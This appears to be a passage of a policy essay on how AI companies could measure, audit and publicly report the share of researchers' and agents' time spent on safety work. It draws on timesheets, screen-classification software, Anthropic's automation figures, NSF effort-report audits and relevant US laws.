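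This weakness protects privacy and may make researchers more honest, because they have less to fear from giving an inconvenient answer. The company still has to protect individual answers, because each one records what a named person was doing at a particular moment, such as fixing a product at 2:37. LSE lets only the TRAC team in its finance division see individual returns. A company could do the same and remove the names once it has followed up on missing answers.

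Timesheets are better for measuring the time of a particular person or the time spent on a particular project. If a foundation pays for half of a researcher's time on an interpretability study, five prompts can't show whether the researcher spent that much time on it, but 13 weekly timesheets might. Sampling is better for estimating the share of research time that goes to safety across a company, if nearly everyone responds, because it is cheaper and the prompts are harder to answer from habit.

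## Classifying work from computer records and AI agents' logs

Timesheets and random prompts both rely on researchers to describe their own work. A researcher's computer already records much of her day, and software could use that record to estimate the percentage of her time spent on each activity. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed that AI companies use an AI system to look at what is on each researcher's screen and sort it into categories of activity. They nicknamed the idea "AI-powered Toggl", after a time-tracking app.

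Eight of the suggested categories cover ordinary research, such as writing code, designing experiments, reading papers and attending meetings. Three more cover work with AI: instructing coding assistants, reviewing their output, and working out why the assistants made mistakes. The company would report the mean and median percentage of time spent in each category across all its researchers, and track how these figures change.

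If researchers spent less time writing code and more time reviewing an AI's code, Chan and colleagues would take that as strong evidence of automation. To measure the share of time spent on safety, the company would also have to label each activity's purpose.

The software could take the purpose of the work from its project. If the company has already classified each project under its codebook, and the software can tell which project a file or an experiment belongs to, it can assign both an activity and a purpose to every minute. But whoever labels a project then decides how thousands of hours are counted.

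The company should publish the mean safety share rather than the median. If 40 of 200 researchers do only safety work and the other 160 do none, the mean is 20% but the median is 0%. If 101 did only safety work and the rest did none, the median would be 100%.

Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as moderate. Somebody has to write the software, which they suggest nonprofits could do, and they expect the job to get easier as AI tools improve. They also list limits. The software can't record the time a researcher spends thinking about a problem away from the office, or how much mental effort an hour took. Time is a poor guide to the quality of the work, and comparing researchers with different skills or problems is hard. Time could also shift because the company changed its priorities, even if automation stayed the same. That last limit doesn't matter when measuring the share of time spent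 on safety, because outsiders want that figure to reflect changes in priorities.

### What computer records show and miss

Companies also have other records of their researchers' work, and each covers a different part of the week.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Scheduled meetings, their length and the guest list | Whether she went, and what she did on her laptop during the meeting |
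| Code changes | What changed, in which project, and when she submitted it | How long the change took, and the attempts she threw away |
| Documents | When she typed or commented | Most of the reading and thinking behind a paragraph |
| Task tracker | The project, and often the reason for it | Hours, and small favors for other teams |
| Screen | Minutes in each program | Conversations away from the desk and work on paper |

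The task tracker is the best of these sources for identifying what work was for, but about the worst for measuring how long it took, so a company would have to combine it with another source.

Code changes used to show roughly who was working on what, but they are now a poor measure of how people spend their time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. A company that converted code changes into hours would credit that engineer with years of work in a month. It would also learn nothing useful about how another Anthropic employee, who hadn't personally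 written any code for about five months, had spent that time.

The biggest gap in these records is time spent thinking and talking. Suppose a researcher works 50 hours in a week and the software can classify 35 of them, including 7 hours of safety work, or 20% of the classified time. The researcher spends the other 15 hours talking with colleagues, drawing on a whiteboard and reading on paper. The true share of safety work could be anywhere from 14%, if none of those 15 hours went to safety, to 44%, if all of them did.

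Leaving out the missing hours assumes that they divide in the same way as the rest. This could understate safety, because fixing a product before a launch happens mostly on a screen, while someone working out a new idea in alignment may spend half the day away from one. Some of the blank time may also have been breaks, such as lunch. The company could find out whether the researcher was working, and on what, by sending random prompts only about the blank periods. For this researcher, the prompts would then cover 15 working hours instead of 50.

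An exact log can still measure the wrong thing, as happened with the plugin that sorted developers' testing time by file. Before an AI company relies on software to classify work from logs, it should run the software for a few weeks while also asking researchers at random times what they are working on, and then examine the hours where the two disagree.

### Watching people's screens

Software that reads a researcher's screen also reads her private messages, medical appointments and any job application she is writing. Chan and colleagues expect employees to worry about this. In the same paper, they write that continuous monitoring is "not practical or socially acceptable for humans", as opposed to AI agents. That is a strong objection to their own proposal if the software runs all day and the company keeps what it records.

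Monitoring could also make the reported safety share less accurate. A researcher who tells colleagues she thinks the company neglects safety has more to fear than most from software that reads her screen. She may move those conversations to her phone and do more of her thinking on paper. If safety researchers are warier of monitoring than product engineers, more of their hours will go unrecorded, and the reported share will fall even though nobody has changed what they work on.

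The company could reduce the harm by running the classifier on the researcher's own machine for a few randomly chosen weeks a year. The program would save only the time, the activity and the project, delete the images, and let her correct mistakes. Her manager would not see the images or the saved records.

But once the program has deleted the images, nobody can check whether it classified them correctly. The best compromise is probably to keep the images for a small random sample of 15-minute blocks, let the researcher look through them before reviewers do, and delete them once the reviewers have finished. She should be able to withhold a block without giving a reason, and the company should count it as missing.

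### Correcting the software's mistakes

Reviewers are needed because software that labels most work correctly can still substantially misstate safety's share. Suppose the true share is 20%, and the software correctly labels 85% of safety work (its sensitivity) and 90% of other work (its specificity). It would give a share of 25%. Reviewers classify 1,000 randomly chosen blocks by hand, and the company compares their answers with the software's.

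| Reviewers' answer | Software's label: safety | Software's label: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Other | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The software labels 250 blocks as safety, so it reports 25%. It misses 30 blocks of safety work but mislabels 80 blocks of other work as safety. These errors don't cancel, because there is four times as much other work as safety work. At a company with no safety work, the same software would report 10%.

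Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and the same correction works here:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these numbers, the true share is (0.25 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.15 / 0.75, which is 20%.

The reviewers had already found 200 safety blocks in 1,000, so the company could have reported 20% without any software, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The software reduces that margin to about 1.8 points, roughly what the company would get by hand-checking 1,900 blocks. It has labeled every recorded hour, so the company knows exactly how much work is labeled as safety and how much isn't, and only has to estimate how many labels in each group are wrong. The added precision is modest for a system that reads everyone's screen, so a company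 that wants only an annual total might do better to skip the software and check more blocks or send more prompts.

The software is more useful if the company can apply the same error rates to later periods. Suppose safety's true share rises from 20% to 30% the next year. The software labels 32.5% of the blocks as safety, and the formula corrects this to 30%. The company has to use sensitivity and specificity for this correction. A simpler method would reuse the first year's percentages, when 68% of the blocks labeled as safety and 4% of the others really were safety, but this gives about 25% for the second year and misses half of the rise.

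The correction fails if staff change how they label their work. Suppose the company announces a 25% target for safety work, and product teams begin to put "robustness" in their project names. The software now mislabels 20% of other work as safety, up from 10%. It reports a safety share of 33%, which the old correction lowers only to 31%. The company announces that it has beaten its target, although the true share is still 20%.

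A new hand check would catch this if the reviewers looked at the work itself. They would find that specificity had dropped to 0.80, and the formula would give 20% again. If they saw only the new project names, they would make the same mistakes as the software and agree with it almost perfectly, so the software would appear to have improved. The reviewers therefore need evidence that a team can't rename, such as the results of an experiment or a conversation with the person who ran it.

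They also need to repeat the check every year, and more often after a target is introduced or teams are reorganized. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for how many lines of code they write, and the same rule needs to apply to how many safety hours they record.

### How Anthropic's models graded its research

Anthropic already uses AI to classify its own work, though for a different purpose. In September 2026, it published measurements of how much of its research AI does, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. It estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

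*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic classified its research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 task types, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then examined how people and AI carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude assigned each type a level of automation.

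The levels come from an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything without a person. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI-led, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 (collaboration between people and AI) or higher, and none was at AL5.

The rise from under 1% in February to 26% in August may overstate the change in how people worked. Some of the work may have been just below the line between AL3 and AL4 in February and just above it in August, in which case a small change in how people worked would produce a large change in the figure.

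The larger worry is that the judge was also Claude. A second copy can catch careless mistakes in the first one's account, but both may miss the same errors. A judge that reads only the records would also tend to give the AI too much credit, because an agent leaves a written trace of nearly everything it does, while a researcher who spent a weekend deciding that the experiment was worth running may leave one line in Slack. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure.

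Outsiders could test this fairly easily. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the post, says a check would require, among other things, a shared method and a test of the judge by a third party or another company's model. Park adds that, for the compute figures, Anthropic should publish its category definitions and let someone rerun its classifier on a random subsample. A company that used its own model to decide which hours were safety work would need the same tests. People should also grade some of the sample by hand, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

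Even if the 26% is exactly right, it measures how Anthropic gets tasks done, and nobody can convert it into hours, because a researcher may spend ten minutes on a task that Claude leads or two days checking the result.

### When agents do much of the work

People now do only part of the research, which is a harder problem for time records than classification errors. *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by the company's own researchers (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that by August Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Park's summary puts the number of agents active at once on Anthropic's most used internal platform at about 30,000.

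Suppose a company has 200 researchers, and 40 of them work on safety. Each safety researcher runs 4 agents, and each of the other 160 runs 10. Safety then has 20% of the researchers but only 9% of the agents (160 of 1,760). Even a perfect record of researchers' time would show only the 20%.

Safety researchers might run fewer agents because their work is harder to delegate, because they trust the agents less, or because the company gives them less compute, and the 9% figure can't be used to tell which. It does show that product work is getting far more of the extra labor, which matters to anyone worried about safety falling behind.

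Records of people's time can also leave out safety work done by agents. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Still, a record of people's time would show a few hours of safety work and leave out the agents' 800.

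An hour of a researcher's time also produces more than it used to. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an outside assessment by METR, which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the tests. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speedup to help from AI. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If AI speeds up product research more than safety research, safety could keep 20% of people's hours while producing a shrinking share of the results. Chan and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about their speedups and comparing safety teams with others, which would at least give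 a hint, though people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

AI agents are easier to monitor than people because they have no private lives and produce detailed logs. According to IT之家, Anthropic already monitors its agents' actions and analyzed more than a billion of their decisions from August. In a separate study, Anthropic classified the kind of work done in about 400,000 coding sessions from about 235,000 people, using a method meant to protect their privacy. Labeling sessions as safety or product work should be technically feasible, at least when they belong to a known project.

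The log may still not show the purpose of the work, because an agent can follow the instruction "make this test run faster" without being told whether the test is for a safety study or a launch. The company should label the session with its project when a person starts the agent, and pass the label on to any further agents it starts. Managers could game these labels as easily as the names of projects, so reviewers would also have to check a random sample of sessions.

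Agents' work also needs its own unit of measurement. Counting agents gives the same weight to one that searches a few files for two minutes and one that runs experiments all night. The count also rises whenever an agent splits its task among helpers. Hours of activity are a better measure, but a fast model does more in an hour than a slow one, and an agent may spend much of its time waiting. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. The company should exclude waiting time from the hours and publish compute alongside them.

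Compute can't replace the other figures, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. IT之家 reports that Anthropic gives the same caution.

Those waiting agents are a good reason to keep measuring people's time. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck, and estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If agents are plentiful and attention is scarce, how researchers divide their attention shows what the company gives up to work on safety. Researchers now spend some of that attention building tools to keep track of agents. The company should classify this work by what the agents are working on, or as general work if the tool serves everyone.

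The company shouldn't estimate how a researcher splits her time between projects by counting the agents she has on each, any more than it should estimate a manager's split by counting staff. Two agents on a delicate safety experiment may take up half her day while eight on a product run unattended. Asking her at random times what she is doing works well, however many agents are running.

The company should therefore publish one figure for people's time and another for agents' work, and never add the two together. Suppose 20% of the researchers at the 200-person company work on safety, and last year every researcher ran 4 agents. This year the product researchers run 10 each, and nothing else has changed. A total that counted each agent as a person would show safety falling from 20% to about 10%, and readers might conclude that the company had halved its safety team.

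## Who checks the record and what follows if it is false

If an AI company announced that 25% of its research time went to safety, readers would have only the company's word for it. The government similarly had to take universities' word for their effort reports until auditors started asking the researchers. In 2007 and 2008, NSF's inspector general sent accountants to compare effort reports with other evidence at several of the universities that received the most NSF money.

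### How auditors test an effort report

The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Labor Effort Distribution and Reporting System* (2008) examined a sample of 30 of the 352 Vanderbilt University employees who had charged salary to NSF grants in fiscal year 2006. The auditors collected each person's effort reports, appointment letter, payroll records and grant documents, and recalculated the salary charges. They compared the date on each report with the end of the period it covered, and checked whether the person who signed could have known about the work. They also interviewed all 30 employees about what they had worked on and roughly how much of their time it took.

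Auditors ran nearly the same tests on 30 employees at Berkeley, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Effort Reporting System, University of California* (2008).

| Test | Result | Equivalent at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the charge from the appointment letter | Berkeley used a salary $5,565 too high for one employee and had no letter for three others | Recalculate the safety share from the individual entries |
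| Compare the signing date with the end of the period | 15 of 68 reports at Vanderbilt and 12 of 56 at Berkeley were verifiably on time | Check when researchers made their entries |
| Ask whether the signer knew the work | One department chair at Vanderbilt and two administrators at Berkeley did not | Ask what the person who classified an entry had seen of the work |
| Interview the employee | 5 of 30 at Vanderbilt and 3 of 30 at Berkeley had worked less on the grant than their reports showed | Interview the researcher and look at the work |

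Only the interviews tested whether the percentages were true. One Vanderbilt graduate student had charged his whole salary to an NSF grant for five months while spending half of his research time on a related project for a private sponsor. His paperwork was in order, so recalculating the charge would not have revealed the discrepancy.

The interviews relied on memory too. The auditors visited in May and July 2007, and some of the work they asked about dated from the summer of 2005. One project lead couldn't remember how much effort she had put into two grants that had paid her $13,209. Employees who admitted doing less work than they had reported are still convincing, because they had no obvious reason to invent an overcharge. Confirmations of the reports are weaker evidence, since some employees may have forgotten and others may have wanted to protect the university.

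The five Vanderbilt employees were 17% of the sample, but the overcharge was only 3% of the salaries tested ($17,955). An audit of the share of time spent on safety should likewise report how many entries were wrong and how much the errors changed that share.

Thirty people are too few to estimate a whole university's error rate precisely. With five wrong out of 30, the true error rate among all 352 employees could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 35%. The auditors made no estimate for Vanderbilt and planned to pool results from many universities instead.

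The signatures were poor evidence. Berkeley staff signed 16 of the 56 reports only after the auditors asked for them, and four others were dated before the university sent out the forms. Vanderbilt used the same form for hiring, raises and effort reports. When a student came back from a summer internship, his project lead signed the form to rehire him and apparently also confirmed that he had been working full-time on the grant. An AI company shouldn't put a time certification on a form that people sign for another reason.

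### From the researcher to an outside auditor

At the University of Illinois, project leads confirmed one salary total per project every six months. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Labor Effort Reporting System, University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign* (2008) found that these reports didn't name the employees or show what else they worked on. The university had that information but thought the leads didn't need it, so the leads, like those under payroll certification, couldn't see employees' other work. At an AI company, the researcher should prepare the entry herself, or someone who can see her whole week should classify it from her own description.

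Someone else then has to review the entries. The University of Rochester's *Required Departmental Internal Controls for Sponsored Research Effort Reporting Policy Compliance* (2026) requires administrators in each department to compare three figures for every investigator at least once a quarter: the effort promised to the sponsor, the effort in the payroll system, and the effort the investigator describes when they meet. The meeting makes this a better check than another signature would, but the administrators work for the departments whose grants they are checking.

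An AI company's reviewer shouldn't report to the head of safety or the head of product, and the reviewer's bonus shouldn't depend on the safety share. The reviewer also needs to tell someone who can fix the problems they find. Berkeley's internal auditors had found late certifications for years but told only the departments concerned, so the central office that ran the system didn't know how common they were. At an AI company, it would be better to tell a board committee than the managers whose teams made the entries.

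Rochester allows staff to change certified effort, but they must explain why the first certification was wrong and obtain a new one. The university's auditors check the last three months of salary adjustments for any entered more than 90 days after the pay period began. Staff choose a reason such as "Clerical Error" or "Other Adjustment" from a menu, and the auditors ask for a more detailed one.

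Late corrections deserve the same attention at an AI company, because a few can raise the safety share enough to reach a target. Suppose 300 researchers record 156,000 hours in a quarter, and the draft safety share is 23.8%. Moving 1,872 hours from product to safety, or about six hours per researcher, raises the share to 25%. The company should lock the entries before anyone calculates the share, log every later correction, and publish the share with and without the corrections.

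A company with four times as many product entries as safety entries will probably have more product entries to correct, so more corrections toward safety than away from it wouldn't prove manipulation. A burst of corrections in the week after managers saw the draft would be harder to explain as honest error-fixing.

Finally, an outsider should retest a sample. Federal rules at the time of the NSF audits required universities to have their effort systems independently evaluated, but several hadn't. The University of Wisconsin–Madison hadn't evaluated its old system since at least the early 1990s, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Effort Reporting System* (2009). Berkeley hadn't evaluated its system either, and Illinois had assumed that its annual financial audit was enough.

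An AI company that promised to have its figures checked "periodically" could easily neglect the checks in the same way. It should name the auditor and the date in advance, and let the auditor draw the sample. The company would presumably pay the auditor, as listed companies pay theirs, so a contract for several years would help protect the auditor from being dropped over a bad result.

### What 59 correct entries prove

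Suppose the auditor draws 59 time entries at random, compares each with evidence such as experiment logs, and finds no mistakes. If 5% of all the entries were wrong, each one drawn would have a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 59 were right would be:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

A company with an error rate of 5% or more would therefore pass this test at most 4.8% of the time, so a pass gives the auditor 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the entries are wrong. With 58 entries the chance of passing would be 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest sample that gives this confidence. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong, the auditor needs 299 entries without a mistake.

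If the auditor finds one error among the 59, the result supports only an upper limit of about 8% on the error rate. One error in a sample of 93 would support the 5% limit, but only if the auditor had planned to check 93 from the start. An auditor who checks 59, finds one error and then checks another 34 gives the company a second chance to pass, so a company with a 5% error rate would pass 7.5% of the time.

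The auditor should decide the sample size and what counts as an error in advance. For salary charges, the Council on Governmental Relations says most people agree that a 5% difference calls for an adjustment. An AI company could, for example, ignore errors of less than 15 minutes.

Even if all 59 sampled entries are correct, the reported safety share can still be misleading. If all entries cover the same amount of time and nearly 5% of them record product work as safety, the company could report 25% when the true share is just over 20%. If 299 sampled entries are all correct, the possible overstatement falls to about one percentage point, so a company with a binding target should use the larger sample. If entries vary in length, the auditor should draw them in proportion to their hours, so that an eight-hour entry is 16 times as likely to be drawn as a half-hour one.

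The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every wrong entry. If the evidence is thin and the auditor would notice only half the errors, 59 apparently correct entries support an upper limit of 10% on the error rate instead of 5%. The test also can't find work that nobody recorded. To look for that, the auditor could pick some experiments from the compute logs and some launch meetings from the calendar, and check whether the people involved had entered their time.

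These checks don't test whether the categories make sense. Suppose the codebook counts harmlessness training for a product as safety work, and a researcher records eight hours of it. The auditor finds the training run, confirms that she worked on it that day, and passes the entry. If the codebook had classified the same training as joint work, she would have recorded it that way, and the auditor would have passed that entry too. The auditor should therefore certify only that the entries follow the codebook.

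### What a false figure gains and costs

A university that overstates effort gains money. In the cancer professor's case, it would gain $18,000 but could owe $54,000 in triple damages if caught. A university that cared only about money would therefore cheat unless it thought the chance of getting caught was at least one in three. Penalties for twelve false monthly bills, at the 2008 rates, would lower that threshold to between 10% and 15%.

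An AI company's gains are harder to put a dollar value on. Reporting a high safety share could help it recruit researchers who care about safety, keep the ones it has, and persuade legislators that it doesn't need binding rules. If the figure was found to be false, the company would have no money to repay and would mainly risk losing some trust.

An AI company can also stop publishing the share of its researchers' time that goes to safety as soon as the number becomes embarrassing. A university has to produce some account of the work, because it can't properly charge a salary to a grant without records. If legislators punished false figures heavily but didn't require companies to publish any, most companies' lawyers would probably advise against publishing. Legislators who want honest figures should require publication and be lenient with companies that correct honest mistakes.

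### Whether current law covers a safety share

None of the main US laws that might apply was written specifically to cover researchers' time, so a regulator or investor would have to use a more general rule to challenge a false figure for the share of that time spent on safety.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which include statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported later that month that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, which are not closely related to how staff spend their time.

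If a company misreported how much of its researchers' time goes to safety, the FTC would have a difficult case, because few people choose a chatbot on that basis. The case would be stronger if the company had used the figure in its advertising. Even then, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can order the company to stop, then seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

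Securities law prohibits false statements that would matter to a reasonable investor. It also covers private companies that sell shares, but a listed company, such as Anthropic since November 2026, must make more filings and has more investors who could sue. Under Rule 10b-5, the main antifraud rule, investors must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused them a loss.

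Investors would find it hard to prove that the false figure lost them money. If a company reported that 25% of its researchers' time went to safety and the true share was 10%, some investors might be pleased that more time had gone to products. The Securities and Exchange Commission, however, can sue without proving that investors lost money. If the false figure was in the registration statement for a share offering, investors who sued the company wouldn't have to prove that it knew the figure was false.

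Courts often dismiss investors' claims over vague statements such as "safety is our priority", because reasonable investors don't rely on such statements. A statement that 25% of research hours went to safety is specific enough to disprove. A company therefore takes a greater legal risk by publishing a number than a slogan, although the number is far more useful.

California's SB 53 probably comes closest to covering false claims about the share of researchers' time that goes to safety. It prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable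 in the circumstances.

SB 53 doesn't mention staff time. A false figure for the share of researchers' time spent on safety might still count as a false statement about managing catastrophic risk, especially if the company defined safety narrowly. If the company had promised in its framework to spend 25% of researchers' time on safety, falsely claiming to have kept that promise would be a much clearer violation. A cautious company would therefore leave the percentage out of its framework.

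The whistleblower protections in SB 53 cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they may also exclude the analysts who compile the time records. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but an analyst would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken a law, and it isn't clear that reporting a false safety share breaks one.

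New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers, it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Neither law appears to require companies to report staff time. The Illinois auditors could retest some time entries while at the company, but they would probably have no legal reason to unless the company had committed to spending a certain share of staff time on safety and that commitment was under audit.

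A contract could make a company legally liable for misreporting its safety time. If a federal agency paid the company on the condition that it spent a stated share of its research time on safety, a false report could cost the government money. The False Claims Act might then apply, as it does to universities.

### Objections to publishing a safety share

Staff will probably game a published target. When universities promised a percentage of a researcher's time, the effort report often showed that percentage whatever the researcher had done. This is a problem with targets more than with measurement, so a company could publish the share of its researchers' time that goes to safety for two or three years without setting a target. That would also show how much the figure normally varies.

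If a regulator set a minimum of 25% of researchers' time for safety, auditors could look for clusters of teams reporting just above it. Suppose ten teams ranged from 5% to 60% before the rule and all reported between 25% and 27% a year later. People were probably filling in the number they thought they needed, though the company could have reorganized its research to even out the teams' shares.

Keeping records could also discourage research. A researcher might drop an odd idea because it fits no category, or word an entry carefully because a court could one day read it. The risk of her dropping the idea is small if she only has to answer five random prompts a quarter. Her worry about a court is harder to address, because the company could delete names after the audit but generally can't destroy records relevant to an investigation or lawsuit it expects. It should therefore collect no more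 detail than the auditor needs and tell researchers who could read their entries.

Hours are also a poor measure of results. A researcher can spend a year on alignment and learn nothing, or find a serious flaw in an afternoon. A company's safety share could even rise because its models were misbehaving more often and needed more repairs. This would be a decisive objection if anyone had a good measure of safety results, but nobody does. Some safety tests mostly measure capability, and a year without incidents may be luck.

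Researchers' time still shows what a company gives up for safety. If the share spent on safety fell from 20% to 8% in two years, outsiders would have good reason to ask why, and without the figure they wouldn't know to ask. The company might have a good answer, such as that AI agents had taken over much of the safety work.

### A range, an audited total or nothing

A company that publishes nothing avoids the legal risk, but outsiders then have to estimate safety time by counting job titles. An audited total of, say, 25% is much better because readers know it matches the records, but they can't tell how much of it is joint work. A range such as 18% to 52% shows how much is joint, though it is too wide to settle many arguments.

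I would have the auditor check a range rather than a single total, because it costs the company almost nothing extra. The auditor checks whether each sampled hour was alignment, evaluation, joint or product work, and the same sample supports both ends of the range. A binding target should use the lower end.

A company that considers the figure too sensitive to publish could still share it confidentially. Chan and colleagues suggest giving some measurements only to outside auditors or key government officials, and having governments collect others confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Officials would learn each company's figure, but the public might not. An industry average could also hide how little time the worst company spends on safety. If five companies spent 20% of their research time on safety and a sixth spent 2%, the average would be 17%.

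An unaudited range is still worth publishing if the company also gives its codebook and response rate, since former employees can compare the range with what they saw. An unaudited single figure just above a target is probably worse than no figure, because readers couldn't tell whether the company had measured it or copied it from the plan, and the company would face less pressure to produce a better one.
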